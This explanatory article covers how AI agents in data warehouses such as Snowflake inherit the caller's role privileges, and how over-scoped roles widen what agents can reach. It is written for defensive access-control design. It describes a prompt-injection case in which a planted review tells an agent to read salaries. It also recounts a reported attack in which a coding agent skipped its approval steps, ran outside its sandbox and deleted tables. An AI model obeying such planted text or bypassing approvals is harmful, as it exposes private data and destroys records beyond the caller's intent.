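# Why an AI agent inherits the privileges of the role that invokes it, and how over-scoped roles widen the damage it can do

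## Roles, privileges and agents

An AI agent needs permission for everything it does in a company's computer systems. Many agents have no permissions of their own and act with those of the role their caller was using. A role is a named set of permissions. If the role allows more than the agent's work requires, the agent can use the extra permissions too.

Data warehouses, large databases that combine records from a company's departments for analysis, are a clear example of this arrangement. Snowflake sells a data warehouse as a cloud service and offers AI agents that run inside it. The company also publishes the rules its system uses to allow or refuse access.

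A hypothetical retailer has 400 tables in its data warehouse. A role named ANALYST can read 300 of them, including 9 that hold pay or health data. The retailer sets up an agent to answer questions about product sales, which requires 12 of those 300 tables and none of the 9. If the agent runs under ANALYST, it can also read the other 288 tables, or 96% of those the role can read.

### Principals, privileges and roles

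Most of the vocabulary is decades older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. A principal may be a person's account, a program or a service, and need not correspond to exactly one person. In their example, someone responsible for valuable information sometimes uses the computer for unrelated work, and to prevent accidents logs in for that work as a second principal with no access to the information.

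A privilege is permission to perform one kind of operation on one object. Reading a table and writing to it, for example, require different privileges. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the privilege to read a table is called SELECT. According to Snowflake's *Overview of Access Control*, a query needs SELECT on the table and the USAGE privilege on both the database and the schema, the container within the database that holds the table.

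Granting privileges person by person soon becomes unmanageable. If the retailer had 50 analysts, giving each of them read access to 300 tables would take 15,000 separate grants. With a role, an administrator makes the 300 grants once, to ANALYST, and then assigns the role to 50 people. NIST's *Role Based Access Control*, a project history from the US standards agency, gives much the same reason for the method's success: writing access lists for each user had been costly and prone to error. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the role-based method in 1992. It became an American national standard in 2004, and by 2010 it covered most users in enterprises of 500 people or more.

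That standard, ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004), defines a role as a job function within an organisation, with the authority and responsibility that go with it. It defines a user as a human being, noting that the concept could extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents" but limiting it to people for simplicity. That was reasonable in 2004, but a role designed for a person's job can be too broad for an agent. The ANALYST role covers the whole job of an analyst, who may look into staffing costs one week and stock levels the next. The retailer's agent does one small piece of that job but receives the permissions for all of it.

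An administrator can also grant one role to another, which gives the receiving role all the privileges of the granted one. Snowflake illustrates this with three roles that start with one privilege each: A for Role 1, B for Role 2 and C for Role 3. An administrator grants Role 3 to Role 2, then Role 2 to Role 1, then Role 1 to a user. Role 2 now has privileges B and C, and Role 1 has all three. The user also has all three, despite being assigned only Role 1. In the layout that Snowflake recommends, every chain of custom roles ends in a system role named SYSADMIN, which is granted to a higher role, ACCOUNTADMIN. Both system roles therefore inherit the privileges of all the custom roles in those chains.

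Nesting roles avoids repetition. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, pointed out that large numbers of people in an organisation share the same general permissions, which would be inefficient to repeat for every role. But nesting also means that a role's own list of grants can understate what the role can do. To learn what ANALYST can read, an administrator has to open every role nested inside it, at every level. Ferraiolo and colleagues thought a review of each role's permissions highly desirable, but left it out of their mandatory core because many well-accepted systems at the time did not provide it.

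The word "inherit" has two meanings here. Administrators set up lasting inheritance between roles in advance, while an agent inherits a role's privileges when that role calls it.

### The access check

Each time a principal tries to perform an operation on an object, the system runs a check. The check takes the principal, the operation and the object as inputs and returns yes or no.

ANSI specifies the function precisely, under the name CheckAccess. A session stands in for the principal. A session belongs to one user and has a set of active roles, which may be all of the roles that user holds or only some of them. In symbols, with *s* for the session, *op* for the operation and *ob* for the object:

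CheckAccess(*s*, *op*, *ob*) = yes, if and only if some role *r* active in *s* holds the permission (*op*, *ob*).

Only one active role needs to have the permission, so activating another role can add access but never remove it. Snowflake's sessions work this way for most purposes. Each session has exactly one primary role and any number of secondary roles, and a user can query a table if any of these roles, or any role nested inside them, has the necessary privileges. However, only the primary role can authorize the creation of a new object.

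Snowflake denies access unless a grant allows it, and has no "super-user" who can bypass this check. An administrator's session is checked too, but passes more often.

At the retailer, a session under ANALYST can read the sales tables but not the 100 tables outside the role. It can also read the 9 tables with pay or health data, because ANALYST holds that privilege. The result is the same whether a human analyst is preparing a salary review or an agent tries to read those tables while working on a question about shoe sales. The check works as designed. It compares the request with a list of grants, and its inputs don't include the reason for the request or the name of the person who will read the answer.

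### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own can read and produce text, but it cannot open a database table. Developers create an agent by connecting a model to tools, which are services and programs it can call, and letting it work in a loop. The term "agent" was vague for years, and the software developer Simon Willison once gathered 211 competing definitions. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025), he settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

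Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) describes an agent as a system that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Older chatbots answer a question and stop. Anthropic divides an agent into four components: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model; the tools; and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can reach.

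In an example from Anthropic, an employee asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. Claude does not know the limit, so it may offer to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again. The need for the shared drive arose only halfway through the task. An administrator can read a conventional reporting program's queries in advance because a programmer has already written them, whereas an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

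An agent inside a data warehouse follows much the same loop. Snowflake's product documentation, *Cortex Agents*, describes three steps that the agent repeats as needed. First, it plans how to answer, perhaps splitting the question into parts. Next, it calls tools, one of which turns a plain-English question into an SQL query. Then it examines the results and either calls another tool, asks the user to clarify, or writes its answer. According to Snowflake, an agent with no tools can still hold a conversation but cannot query anything in the account.

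The access check happens in the middle of this loop. Suppose someone asks the retailer's agent which products sold best in March. The model requests a query, and the harness passes the request to the warehouse, which checks the session's roles against the tables in the query. If the roles allow the query, the rows come back as text for the model to read and can affect what it does next. The model chooses the query, but the tools and the role determine which queries can succeed.

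In the examples so far, a person starts the agent and waits for the reply. Always-on agents run continuously, on a schedule or in response to triggers, without someone starting and watching each run. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that, despite the name, such an agent is asleep most of the time. A timer, a background job or a webhook (an automatic message from another program) wakes it. It then completes a stretch of work, saves a record for next time and goes back to sleep.

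A few agents run continuously. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) introduced an open-source system, built with MIT, in which the agent keeps generating thoughts between messages and chooses what to pursue. Consumer products are also moving towards persistent agents. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* reported that OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can connect to more than 4,000 applications and continue a project after the user's session ends. Google's Gemini Spark keeps working while the user's device is off. Some of these agents ask a person for approval. Meta says its agent, Muse, does so when a task requires a decision.

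The access check receives the same three inputs whether a timer or a person starts the run, and the run needs a role either way. But nobody may be watching a run that a timer starts. An analyst who asks about shoe sales and sees salaries in the reply will probably notice. On an unattended run, the agent can read the salaries and act on them before anyone looks.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also supplied the principle by which security engineers still judge such arrangements: every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued for it mainly because it limits the damage that an accident or error can cause. A faulty program can harm only what it can reach, and security engineers now call that reach its blast radius.

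Their second reason was that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators must examine every program that held it, so the search is shorter if fewer programs did. At the retailer, investigators would have to examine the sales agent after a leak of health data simply because it runs under the ANALYST role.

Ferraiolo and colleagues applied the first reason to roles, observing that users who activate only the roles their work requires limit the damage from inadvertent errors. The second login in Saltzer and Schroeder's example is an older way to do the same thing. With either approach, the user can still switch to wider access when a task requires it.

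Saltzer and Schroeder treated their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They thought that if a design departs from one, somebody should check carefully whether the departure matters. The retailer's agent warrants such a check because it has access to 288 tables it doesn't need. A mistaken read of most of these might do little harm, but for the 9 with pay or health data the harm could be serious. An obvious remedy is a role built for the agent, with read access to the 12 tables it needs and nothing else.

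It is hard to know which 12 tables the agent will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put an open question to industry: how can an organisation establish least privilege for an agent when it may be unable to predict fully, at deployment, what the agent will need to do? For a fixed monthly report, an administrator can read the queries and list the tables. If the agent composes its queries as it goes, the administrator has to partly predict the list. The agent will fail on legitimate questions if the list is too short, and will have access it doesn't need if the list is too long. The invented retailer's 12 tables are assumed, but a real retailer would have to work them out from the questions it expects people to ask.

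## How an agent takes on the privileges of the role that calls it

One of the retailer's analysts asks the sales agent which shoes sold best in March. Before the agent can query a table, Snowflake has to determine who is asking and which roles apply to the request. Cortex Agents, Snowflake's service for building and running agents, takes both from the caller.

### From login to query

Snowflake first authenticates the caller, so a program that calls the agent over the web must send proof of identity with its request. Snowflake's *Access control and authentication* lists several accepted forms, including an access token issued to the user and a token signed with the user's private key. Each form ties the request to the analyst's account but doesn't determine what the request may do, because an account can hold several roles.

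The calling program can name a role in a header, a labelled field sent with the request. If it omits the header, Snowflake uses the default role in the user's settings. People using Snowsight, the company's web interface, or CoWork, its chat product, can select a role on screen or use the default. In an ordinary database session, a user without a default role gets PUBLIC, which Snowflake automatically grants to every user and every other role.

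The analyst may therefore never have chosen the ANALYST role for this question. An administrator could have made it the default when the analyst joined, and every request without a header would have used it since.

Snowflake then adds any secondary roles active for the request. It considers these roles in privilege checks and in data protection policies, which hide rows or mask columns depending on who runs the query.

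A caller needs a few grants before the agent will run at all. One is access to Cortex Agents as a feature, which Snowflake gives to PUBLIC by default, so everyone has it until an administrator takes it away. The caller's active role also needs USAGE on the agent and on the database and schema that contain it. Some role in the session must have USAGE on the computing cluster that runs the agent's queries. (Snowflake calls such a cluster a warehouse, which is confusing in a product that is itself a data warehouse.)

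These grants let the analyst use the agent, but they don't give access to any tables. Snowflake warns that USAGE on the agent is not enough. The agent runs under the roles active in the caller's session, so the caller also needs an active role with access to the data and services the agent's tools use.

When the agent's loop starts, Snowflake checks the query for March sales against the session's roles. It checks the model's next query, for the number of returns for the ten best sellers, against the same roles. The agent presents no credential of its own at either check. If the caller's roles can't use one of the agent's tools, the run continues with the others by default.

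Snowflake also lets users call an agent from inside an SQL statement. Such a call can run in the background for up to six hours, even if the program that started it disconnects. If the analyst asked a question and went home, the agent could keep working under the analyst's roles.

### The union of the caller's roles

Write P(*r*) for the set of privileges that role *r* holds, including those it inherits from roles nested inside it. For a session with primary role *r*₀ and secondary roles *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the privileges available to the agent are:

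P(session) = P(*r*₀) ∪ P(*r*₁) ∪ … ∪ P(*r*ₙ)

The symbol ∪ means union, so a privilege counts if at least one of the roles has it, except for creating new objects. Snowflake also lets administrators grant privileges directly to a user, but these join the union only when the session has all of the user's secondary roles switched on. PUBLIC's privileges are always in the union because every role includes PUBLIC.

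With ANALYST as the only active role, the union is the 300 tables that ANALYST can read. Suppose the analyst also helps with the annual accounts and so holds a second role, YEAR_END, which can read 60 tables, including 20 that ANALYST can already read. If YEAR_END is active as a secondary role, the union is 300 + 60 − 20 = 340 tables. The sales agent needs only 12, so it now has access to 328 that it doesn't need, although nobody has changed the agent or the ANALYST role.

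An analyst who selects a narrower primary role also has to switch off the secondary roles to reduce the total. Say the retailer has a role named SALES_READER, limited to the 12 sales tables. If the analyst selects it as the primary role while ANALYST and YEAR_END remain active as secondary roles, the total is still 340.

Many users will not know that they have secondary roles switched on. Snowflake's *Default value of DEFAULT_SECONDARY_ROLES object property on users changed to (‘ALL’)* announced in 2024 that an empty setting, which used to mean no default secondary roles, would now mean all of them. A new session for a user with an empty setting therefore starts with the privileges of every role the user holds. Snowflake put the change into one release, then left it disabled in the next to give customers more time to evaluate it, and published a script for those who wanted to keep the old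 behaviour.

Snowflake recommends secondary roles for companies with many small roles, which would otherwise have to build a larger role each time somebody needed to combine tables from two databases. But secondary roles were designed for people who write their own queries, and an agent called from the same session also gets the combined privileges.

How much of the union an agent can use also depends on its tools. Cortex Analyst, the tool that writes SQL from plain English, works from a semantic view, which describes particular tables and what their columns mean. An agent with only that tool and a view of 12 tables cannot query a thirteenth, however broad the caller's roles are. The retailer's agent is less confined because it has a general SQL tool. Snowflake's *Use Cortex Agents and MCP servers in an app* describes a similar option, a set of tools that lets an agent write and run its own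 read-only SQL. An agent with such a tool can read everything the union allows.

### Why designers use the caller's privileges

Programmers call this arrangement caller's rights, a term from stored procedures, which are small programs kept inside a database. According to Snowflake's *Understanding caller's rights and owner's rights stored procedures*, a caller's-rights procedure runs with the privileges of the role that called it and cannot execute any statement that the caller could not execute outside the procedure.

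Under this rule, the agent gives the analyst no new access, because the analyst could already have read all 340 tables by typing SQL. A company that has already decided who may see what doesn't have to decide again before it switches an agent on. The masking rules still apply, and if an administrator removes a privilege, the agent loses it at the same moment as the person.

It also means the retailer needs only one sales agent. A store manager whose role can read 20 tables and an analyst whose roles can read 340 can ask the same agent questions and get answers drawn from different data. Snowflake gave this as a reason for a change it made in September 2026, saying customers would not have to maintain a separate agent for each level of privilege.

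Accountability is also easier when an agent acts through the analyst's session, because the access records carry the analyst's name. Snowflake's *Introduction to tasks* similarly notes that when a scheduled job runs as a named user, the logs attribute its operations to that user instead of to a general system account.

A record that the analyst's account read the pay table does not by itself show whether the analyst or a model wrote the query. To help distinguish the two, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, marks every request an agent makes through one of the connecting servers that AWS operates. Administrators can then write separate rules for agents and for people. The marker doesn't appear if the agent calls AWS directly.

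The larger gap is that the assurance about access compares the agent's permissions with the analyst's, without accounting for how the analyst would use them. Most people use a small part of the access they hold. An analyst with access to 340 tables may open a dozen in a month, and will usually know why. AWS explains the difference with the example of a developer whose role allows every operation on the company's stored files, including deletion. The company accepts such a broad role because the developer recognises production data and can judge what is safe to delete. An agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds, and may conclude from faulty reasoning that heavily used files are idle and can be deleted.

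Under caller's rights, the agent therefore has the same access as its caller, but a task nearly always needs less. For the question about shoes, the agent can access 328 more tables than it needs.

### The same request under three arrangements

Two common alternatives are to run a program with its owner's privileges or to give an agent its own account and role. The differences are clearest when a question involves sensitive data. Suppose a store manager and an analyst both ask how average pay in the shoe department compares with its sales. The analyst's 340 tables include pay data, but the manager's 20 do not.

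Under caller's rights, the manager's pay query fails and the analyst's succeeds. The analyst's agent can read every individual salary to compute the average, and could include them in its answer.

With owner's rights, the caller's own read access no longer matters. Snowflake illustrates this with two roles, Doctor and Nurse. Doctor can delete rows from a table of medical records and Nurse cannot. Doctor creates an owner's-rights procedure that deletes rows more than seven years old, and grants Nurse permission to run it. Nurse can now delete old rows through the procedure, but still can't delete a recent one, because the procedure has no code for that.

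The retailer could do the same with pay. The human resources department writes a procedure that returns only a department's average salary, and the agent calls it as a tool. Through this tool, the manager and the analyst can both see the average but not anyone's individual salary. For this request, owner's rights are more restrictive than caller's rights under ANALYST. Database companies disagree on which should be standard. Snowflake's procedures have owner's rights unless the creator specifies otherwise. Oracle also defaults to owner's rights, but *Invoker's Rights and Definer's Rights (AUTHID Property)* explains that this is only for compatibility with older programs and recommends caller's rights.

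The protection in the pay example comes entirely from the procedure's code. Without code that restricts the output, owner's rights give the owner's access to anyone who may use the program. This applies to Cortex Search, which agents commonly use to look things up in documents and other text. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Search*, the service searches with owner's rights, and a caller needs only USAGE on the service and on the database and schema that hold it.

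*Unexpected behavior in Snowflake's Cortex AI* (2025), by the data security company Cyera, showed how a search service can expose data that its user isn't allowed to see. The researchers started with a table of salaries and a masking policy that showed the real figures to administrators and asterisks to everyone else. They used the top administrative role to create a search service over the table, then gave an ordinary analyst account permission to use it. The salaries were masked when the analyst account queried the table directly, but they came back in plain text through the search service because it ran with the administrator's privileges.

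Cyera regarded this as a misconfiguration that a less privileged owner would have prevented, and noted that owner's rights can serve least privilege when an administrator sets them up carefully. In response, Snowflake clarified its documentation and planned clearer warnings and a caller's-rights option for some uses. The finding still weakens the assurance that an agent gives its callers no new access, which holds only if every tool the agent has also runs on caller's rights.

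Snowflake does not support agents that run with owner's rights, but an agent can end up in much the same position through the program that calls it. According to Snowflake, Streamlit apps, which are small web applications that companies build inside Snowflake, run with their owner's privileges. If such an app calls an agent under its own identity, Snowflake checks the app's privileges, not those of the person using it. Obsidian Security's *Securing Snowflake Cortex* (2026) states that agents inherit every grant of the calling role and can therefore read a table the person asking never had access to. This seems to contradict the rule, but both can be true if the call is made under someone else's role or a program's.

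Nested procedures raise a similar difficulty. In Snowflake, a caller's-rights procedure keeps that status only if every procedure above it in the call chain also has caller's rights. A single owner's-rights procedure changes the identity under which everything below it runs, so an administrator who inspects only the last procedure would misidentify whose privileges it uses.

The third arrangement gives the agent its own role. At the retailer, this might be SALES_AGENT, with access to the 12 sales tables. The question about pay then fails for both the manager and the analyst. AWS uses this arrangement for agents on its hosting service, where the company configures the agent's role. Agents on a developer's own machine use whatever credentials the developer has set up there, which is closer to caller's rights.

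| Arrangement | Privileges that count | Store manager asks about pay | Analyst asks about pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's rights | All active roles of the caller | Query fails | Query succeeds and can include individual salaries | Access extends far beyond the task when the caller's roles are broad |
| Owner's-rights procedure that returns averages | The role that owns the procedure | Receives the average | Receives the average | Every caller gets whatever the code lets through |
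| Dedicated role with 12 sales tables | The agent's own role | Query fails | Query fails | Everyone gets the same access, whatever their own privileges |

### The confused deputy

Programs with more authority than their users caused trouble long before language models. The best-known case comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy called it a nearly true story, set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

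Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file named STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a special licence to write files in SYSX.

SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, which were lost.

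The user had no authority to overwrite BILL, and the compiler had it only so that it could record statistics. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and its caller's permissions, and could not specify which to use for a particular file. He therefore called it a confused deputy.

He found fault with each of the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access to the directory. If it refused only the name BILL, the other sensitive files there would remain exposed, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong only when the compiler received its licence. To notice that, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

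Tymshare eventually added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then ask to open the debugging file on the user's authority alone, so a request for BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules kept growing. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

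His preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it, and a user without access to BILL would have no capability for that file to give.

Cyera's search service was in much the same position as the compiler, since it had an administrator's access and took requests from an analyst's account. A dedicated agent can end up in that position too. If SALES_AGENT could read pay data, the store manager could get that data through the agent even though the manager's own role can't read it. The manager might do this unintentionally, just by asking why a department's costs had risen.

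### When the text comes from someone else

An agent that runs with caller's rights avoids Hardy's problem when the caller types the request and no tool runs with owner's rights. The agent then has only the caller's authority, so the store manager can't gain extra privileges through it.

But the model also reads text that the caller didn't write. The retailer's agent might read customer reviews to explain a drop in shoe sales, and one review might include an instruction to look up staff salaries and add them to the summary. If the model follows that instruction, this is prompt injection. The customer has no account in the data warehouse, but the agent sends the query in a session under ANALYST, which may read the pay tables, so the check allows it.

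*When your Snowflake AI agent can query everything you can query*, published by the industry group Identity Defined Security Alliance, describes an attack demonstrated on Cortex Code, the coding agent Snowflake released in February 2026. Researchers at the security firm PromptArmor hid an instruction in the introductory file of an untrusted code repository. Cortex Code read the file during ordinary work, skipped the steps that required human approval, and ran a malicious script outside its protected environment. The script used Snowflake credentials already stored for the agent to copy and delete tables. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw.

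Whether this makes the agent a confused deputy depends on how strictly one takes Hardy's account. The agent qualifies in the looser sense that most people now give the term, where someone with little authority gets a program to misuse greater authority. But Hardy attributed the problem to two sources of authority, whereas the agent has one source of authority and two sources of instructions, the caller and the writer of the text. Hardy's paper also mentions a "companion problem" that fits more closely, which is that anyone who runs a program yields their authority to it. Trojan horses, harmful programs disguised as useful ones, depend on this. An injected agent differs from a Trojan horse in that its makers are honest and the hostile part arrives later, as data.

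The stricter reading is still useful for judging remedies. Tymshare's repair would not help here, because the agent could accurately declare that it was reading the pay table on the analyst's authority, and the query would succeed. Hardy's capabilities would help up to a point. If the analyst's question came with access to only the 12 sales tables, the instruction in the review could not make the agent read the pay data, but it could still make the agent misreport the sales figures.

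So caller's rights protect well against a curious store manager, but they give little protection against someone who writes a hostile review. They block only what the caller's own roles exclude, and those roles together cover 340 tables.

### A separate identity for the agent

In July 2026 Microsoft argued that companies should treat every agent as a principal in its own right. Each agent would have a unique identity, a named person responsible for it, and a written statement of what it may do and why. Administrators would build its roles around small tasks, such as drafting a support ticket, rather than teams or departments.

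Much of Microsoft's case concerns what happens after something goes wrong. It observed that teams often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, under permissions delegated by a user, or under a mix of the two. When an incident occurs, investigators may learn from the logs which tool ran, but they can't establish who authorized the action, under which role, or whether it fell within the agent's purpose. If the agent has a separate identity, investigators can tell its queries from the analyst's in the records, and an administrator can shut it off without locking the analyst out.

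The other advantage, which the retailer would gain from SALES_AGENT, is that the agent's access can stay limited to 12 tables whoever calls it. A hostile review could then do no more when a senior analyst calls the agent than when a trainee does. IDSA likewise recommends building Snowflake roles for the agent and warns against reusing roles meant for developers and analysts. Microsoft sells identity-management software and so has something to gain from more identities to manage, but the argument for the 12-table limit doesn't depend on whose software the retailer buys.

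An agent's role becomes a problem when the agent serves people with different access. If the human resources department starts asking the retailer's agent about staffing costs, SALES_AGENT will need access to the pay tables. A question from human resources and the same question from a store manager will then reach the warehouse under the same principal and get the same answer. Masking rules that depend on the user's role will also stop distinguishing between them, because the session uses the agent's role. Microsoft acknowledged that an agent may retrieve or summarise sensitive data for people who are not meant to see it if nobody has scoped the controls properly.

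The retailer could run a separate agent for each audience, but it would then have to maintain them all, which caller's rights avoids. Or it could send the user's identity with each request and check that as well. Microsoft recommends that logs include the name of the user the agent acted for, and that every service the agent calls check roles and scope again. Only the second would stop the store manager, because logging a name doesn't restrict access. Snowflake makes a similar double check for agents that come with third-party apps, requiring both that the user hold the privilege and that an administrator has allowed the app to use it.

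A dedicated identity is therefore safest where everyone who can call the agent is allowed to see everything the agent can read. At the retailer, the 12 sales tables probably meet that condition, but the pay tables certainly do not.

### Which identity a scheduled agent uses

When an agent runs at three in the morning, nobody is there to select a role. Snowflake's rules for this depend on the product.

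Cortex Code (CoCo) can run a saved prompt on a schedule. Snowflake calls these runs automations, and its release note *Aug 21, 2026* (2026) announced their public preview. The privilege to create them is granted to PUBLIC by default, so every user has it. Each run executes as the user who created the automation, which Snowflake's *CoCo automations in CLI and Snowsight (Preview)* calls a caller's-rights model. The run starts with that user's default role and adds their default secondary roles. It doesn't use the role that was active when the user created the automation, which Snowflake doesn't record.

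Even a careful analyst can give an automation more access than intended. Suppose the analyst switches to SALES_READER, turns off all secondary roles and tests a prompt for a nightly sales summary. The test has access to 12 tables and works well, so the analyst saves the prompt as an automation. That night it runs under the default role, ANALYST, with YEAR_END as a default secondary role, and has access to 340 tables. If the default role is instead narrower than the one used in the test, the nightly run fails or returns an incomplete summary.

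Snowflake documents this behaviour and advises users to narrow their default roles instead of switching roles before they create an automation. It also warns that approval prompts are off during these runs, so the agent's tools can execute without waiting for a person. Narrowing the defaults also restricts the analyst's everyday sessions, which start from the same settings.

CoWork has its own automations, which email a report on a schedule. The feature is on by default for all users. Snowflake says these automations also run with caller's rights, so each run uses the person's own role and computing cluster and reflects the permissions they have that day. If an analyst moves to another department and loses access to the sales tables, the next report will reflect that loss.

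Ordinary scheduled jobs in Snowflake, which run fixed SQL or stored procedures without an agent, work differently. By default, a system service runs them with the privileges of the role that owns the job, rather than as an individual user. Snowflake says this keeps a job running if an employee leaves or loses a role. A company can choose to run a job as a particular user, but for production work Snowflake recommends creating a separate service user. It notes that a job that runs as a person gets all of that person's privileges, including any granted after the job was set up.

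The same reasoning applies even more strongly to an agent, which writes its queries as it runs. Yet CoCo automations have no setting for a different user or role, so a company that wants a dedicated identity for one has to create it from a service user's account. At the retailer, an administrator could give that user SALES_READER as its default role and explicitly set its default secondary roles to none, since an empty setting would now mean all of them.

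## How roles come to hold more than the work needs

A role is over-scoped if it holds privileges that the work done under it doesn't need. Write P(*r*) for the privileges of role *r*, as before, and N(*w*) for the privileges that a piece of work *w* needs. The excess is what remains of the first set after taking away the second:

Excess(*r*, *w*) = P(*r*) \ N(*w*)

For the retailer's sales agent under ANALYST, P contains 300 tables and N contains 12 of them, so the excess is 288.

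A list of grants can't show by itself whether a role is over-scoped, because the formula also depends on the work. Suppose the retailer's 50 analysts between them read 280 of the 300 tables in a year, to answer questions about staffing, stock and suppliers that nobody could have listed in advance. For their work, ANALYST has 20 excess tables instead of 288, and few administrators would bother to trim the role.

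A count also treats all tables alike, although the 9 with pay or health data make up only 3% of the agent's excess.

### Grants that cover whole databases and other roles

An administrator could grant ANALYST its 300 tables one at a time, but Snowflake offers a shorter way. Snowflake's *Using inherited grants* gives this example:

`GRANT INHERITED SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN DATABASE sales_db TO ROLE analyst;`

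The role can then read every table in the database, including any created later. Snowflake records the privilege once instead of once per table.

Suppose 260 of ANALYST's tables come from a grant like this, on a database that several departments share. If the purchasing department adds a table of supplier prices, ANALYST can read it immediately and the agent's excess rises to 289. Nobody has to decide that analysts, let alone the sales agent, should see supplier prices.

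A related option, the future grant, applies only to new tables. According to Snowflake's *GRANT &lt;privileges&gt;*, an administrator can revoke a future grant at any time. This stops the role from gaining privileges on new tables, but the role keeps the privileges it has already gained on existing ones.

ANALYST might have access to its other 40 tables through a nested role. Suppose HR_READER can read those tables, including the 9 with pay or health data, and an administrator once ran `GRANT ROLE HR_READER TO ROLE ANALYST` so that the analysts could help with a staffing review. Nobody revoked the grant when the review ended. ANALYST's own list of grants now has one line for the shared database and one for HR_READER, so someone reading it would see no mention of pay.

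One company combined broad grants with roles made up of other roles. In GitLab's *Permifrost should support 'grant select on all tables in schema'*, a request to the developers of a tool for managing Snowflake permissions, a team with about 60 users and 70 roles said it commonly granted read access to an entire database or schema. Some of its databases had thousands of tables. Each user also had a personal role, to which the team added other roles, such as one for reading the whole warehouse.

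### Borrowed roles and accounts that only gain access

The quickest way to give an agent a role is to reuse an existing one. IDSA observes that data engineers, analysts and automated data pipelines often have read access to large parts of a warehouse, sometimes to every schema in a database. Narrowing those roles takes time and cooperation, and teams rarely make it a priority. An agent that runs under one of them inherits excess access that built up before anyone thought of using an agent.

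Over-scoped access also occurs outside data warehouses. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep their code in repositories. If the user signs it in with a broad access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

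A separate account for the agent avoids this at first, but the account's privileges can grow. Suppose the retailer's SALES_AGENT role starts with access to its 12 sales tables. In March the marketing team wants to ask about campaigns, so an administrator grants the role 8 more. In June the administrator adds another 15 for a delivery trial that ends in August. By autumn the role can read 35 tables but needs only 20. Each grant was reasonable at the time, but nobody was responsible for revoking the last 15.

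IDSA describes the same pattern in accounts that companies create for "the agent" without defining what it may access or when the account should close. It warns that within months such an account can have access that no reviewer could easily justify. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that connect models to tools, lists a similar problem in which developers request more permissions as they add features but don't give any up when they drop features.

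Some accounts keep their permissions when no one is responsible for them any longer. Veza, which sells identity-security software, found that 824,000 of the accounts it examined, or 8%, had working permissions but no human owner in company staff records.

### Defaults chosen for easy setup

Some roles are too broad from the start because a supplier's software created them that way. For example, the command-line starter toolkit for AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, automatically creates a role for a new agent if the developer doesn't name one.

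*Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in April 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined what that automatic role allowed. It found that several permissions used a wildcard, an asterisk that matches every resource of a given type, so they applied across the whole AWS account instead of only to the one agent.

| Resource | What the automatic role allowed | What a role for one agent would name |
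|---|---|---|
| Memory, where agents store conversations and context | Reading and changing the memory of every agent in the account | That agent's own memory |
| Code interpreters, which run code that agents write | Using every interpreter | The interpreter the agent needs, if any |
| Container images, the packaged software that agents and other programs run from | Downloading images from every repository | The repository with that agent's image |
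| Other agents | Starting any of them | Only the agents it has to work with, if any |

The permissions for interpreters and other agents could give the role even broader access than is apparent from the wildcards. Each interpreter runs under its own role, so an agent allowed to use all of them can indirectly use privileges its own role lacks.

Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the automatic roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. The warning helps developers who read it, but those who let the toolkit create the role may never have looked at its permissions.

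AWS's *Runtime Permissions* includes a sample role that can download images from every repository and use every model, but for production it recommends a narrower role that names the agent's own repository and specific models (two in its example). The sample role in the newer guide, *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, has no access to memories, interpreters or other agents, but still covers every image repository in the account.

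The same approach appears in role manager, a feature AWS (2026) released in August that creates roles for several of its services as developers set them up. It is on by default in accounts opened through the company's new sign-up process. When a developer creates a small program on Lambda, AWS's service for running code on demand, role manager gives the program a ready-made set of permissions named PowerUserAccess, which covers AWS services in general but not the management of users, roles or account settings. AWS advises customers to turn role manager off and narrow its roles before a product goes live. Turning it off doesn't change the existing roles, so someone still has to narrow them.

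Snowflake made a milder choice of this kind when it gave everyone the privilege to run scheduled agent tasks, to reduce what it calls "onboarding friction". Administrators previously had to grant that privilege. The change gives nobody new access to data, but anyone with an over-scoped role can now schedule an agent to run under that role without asking an administrator.

### The case for broad roles

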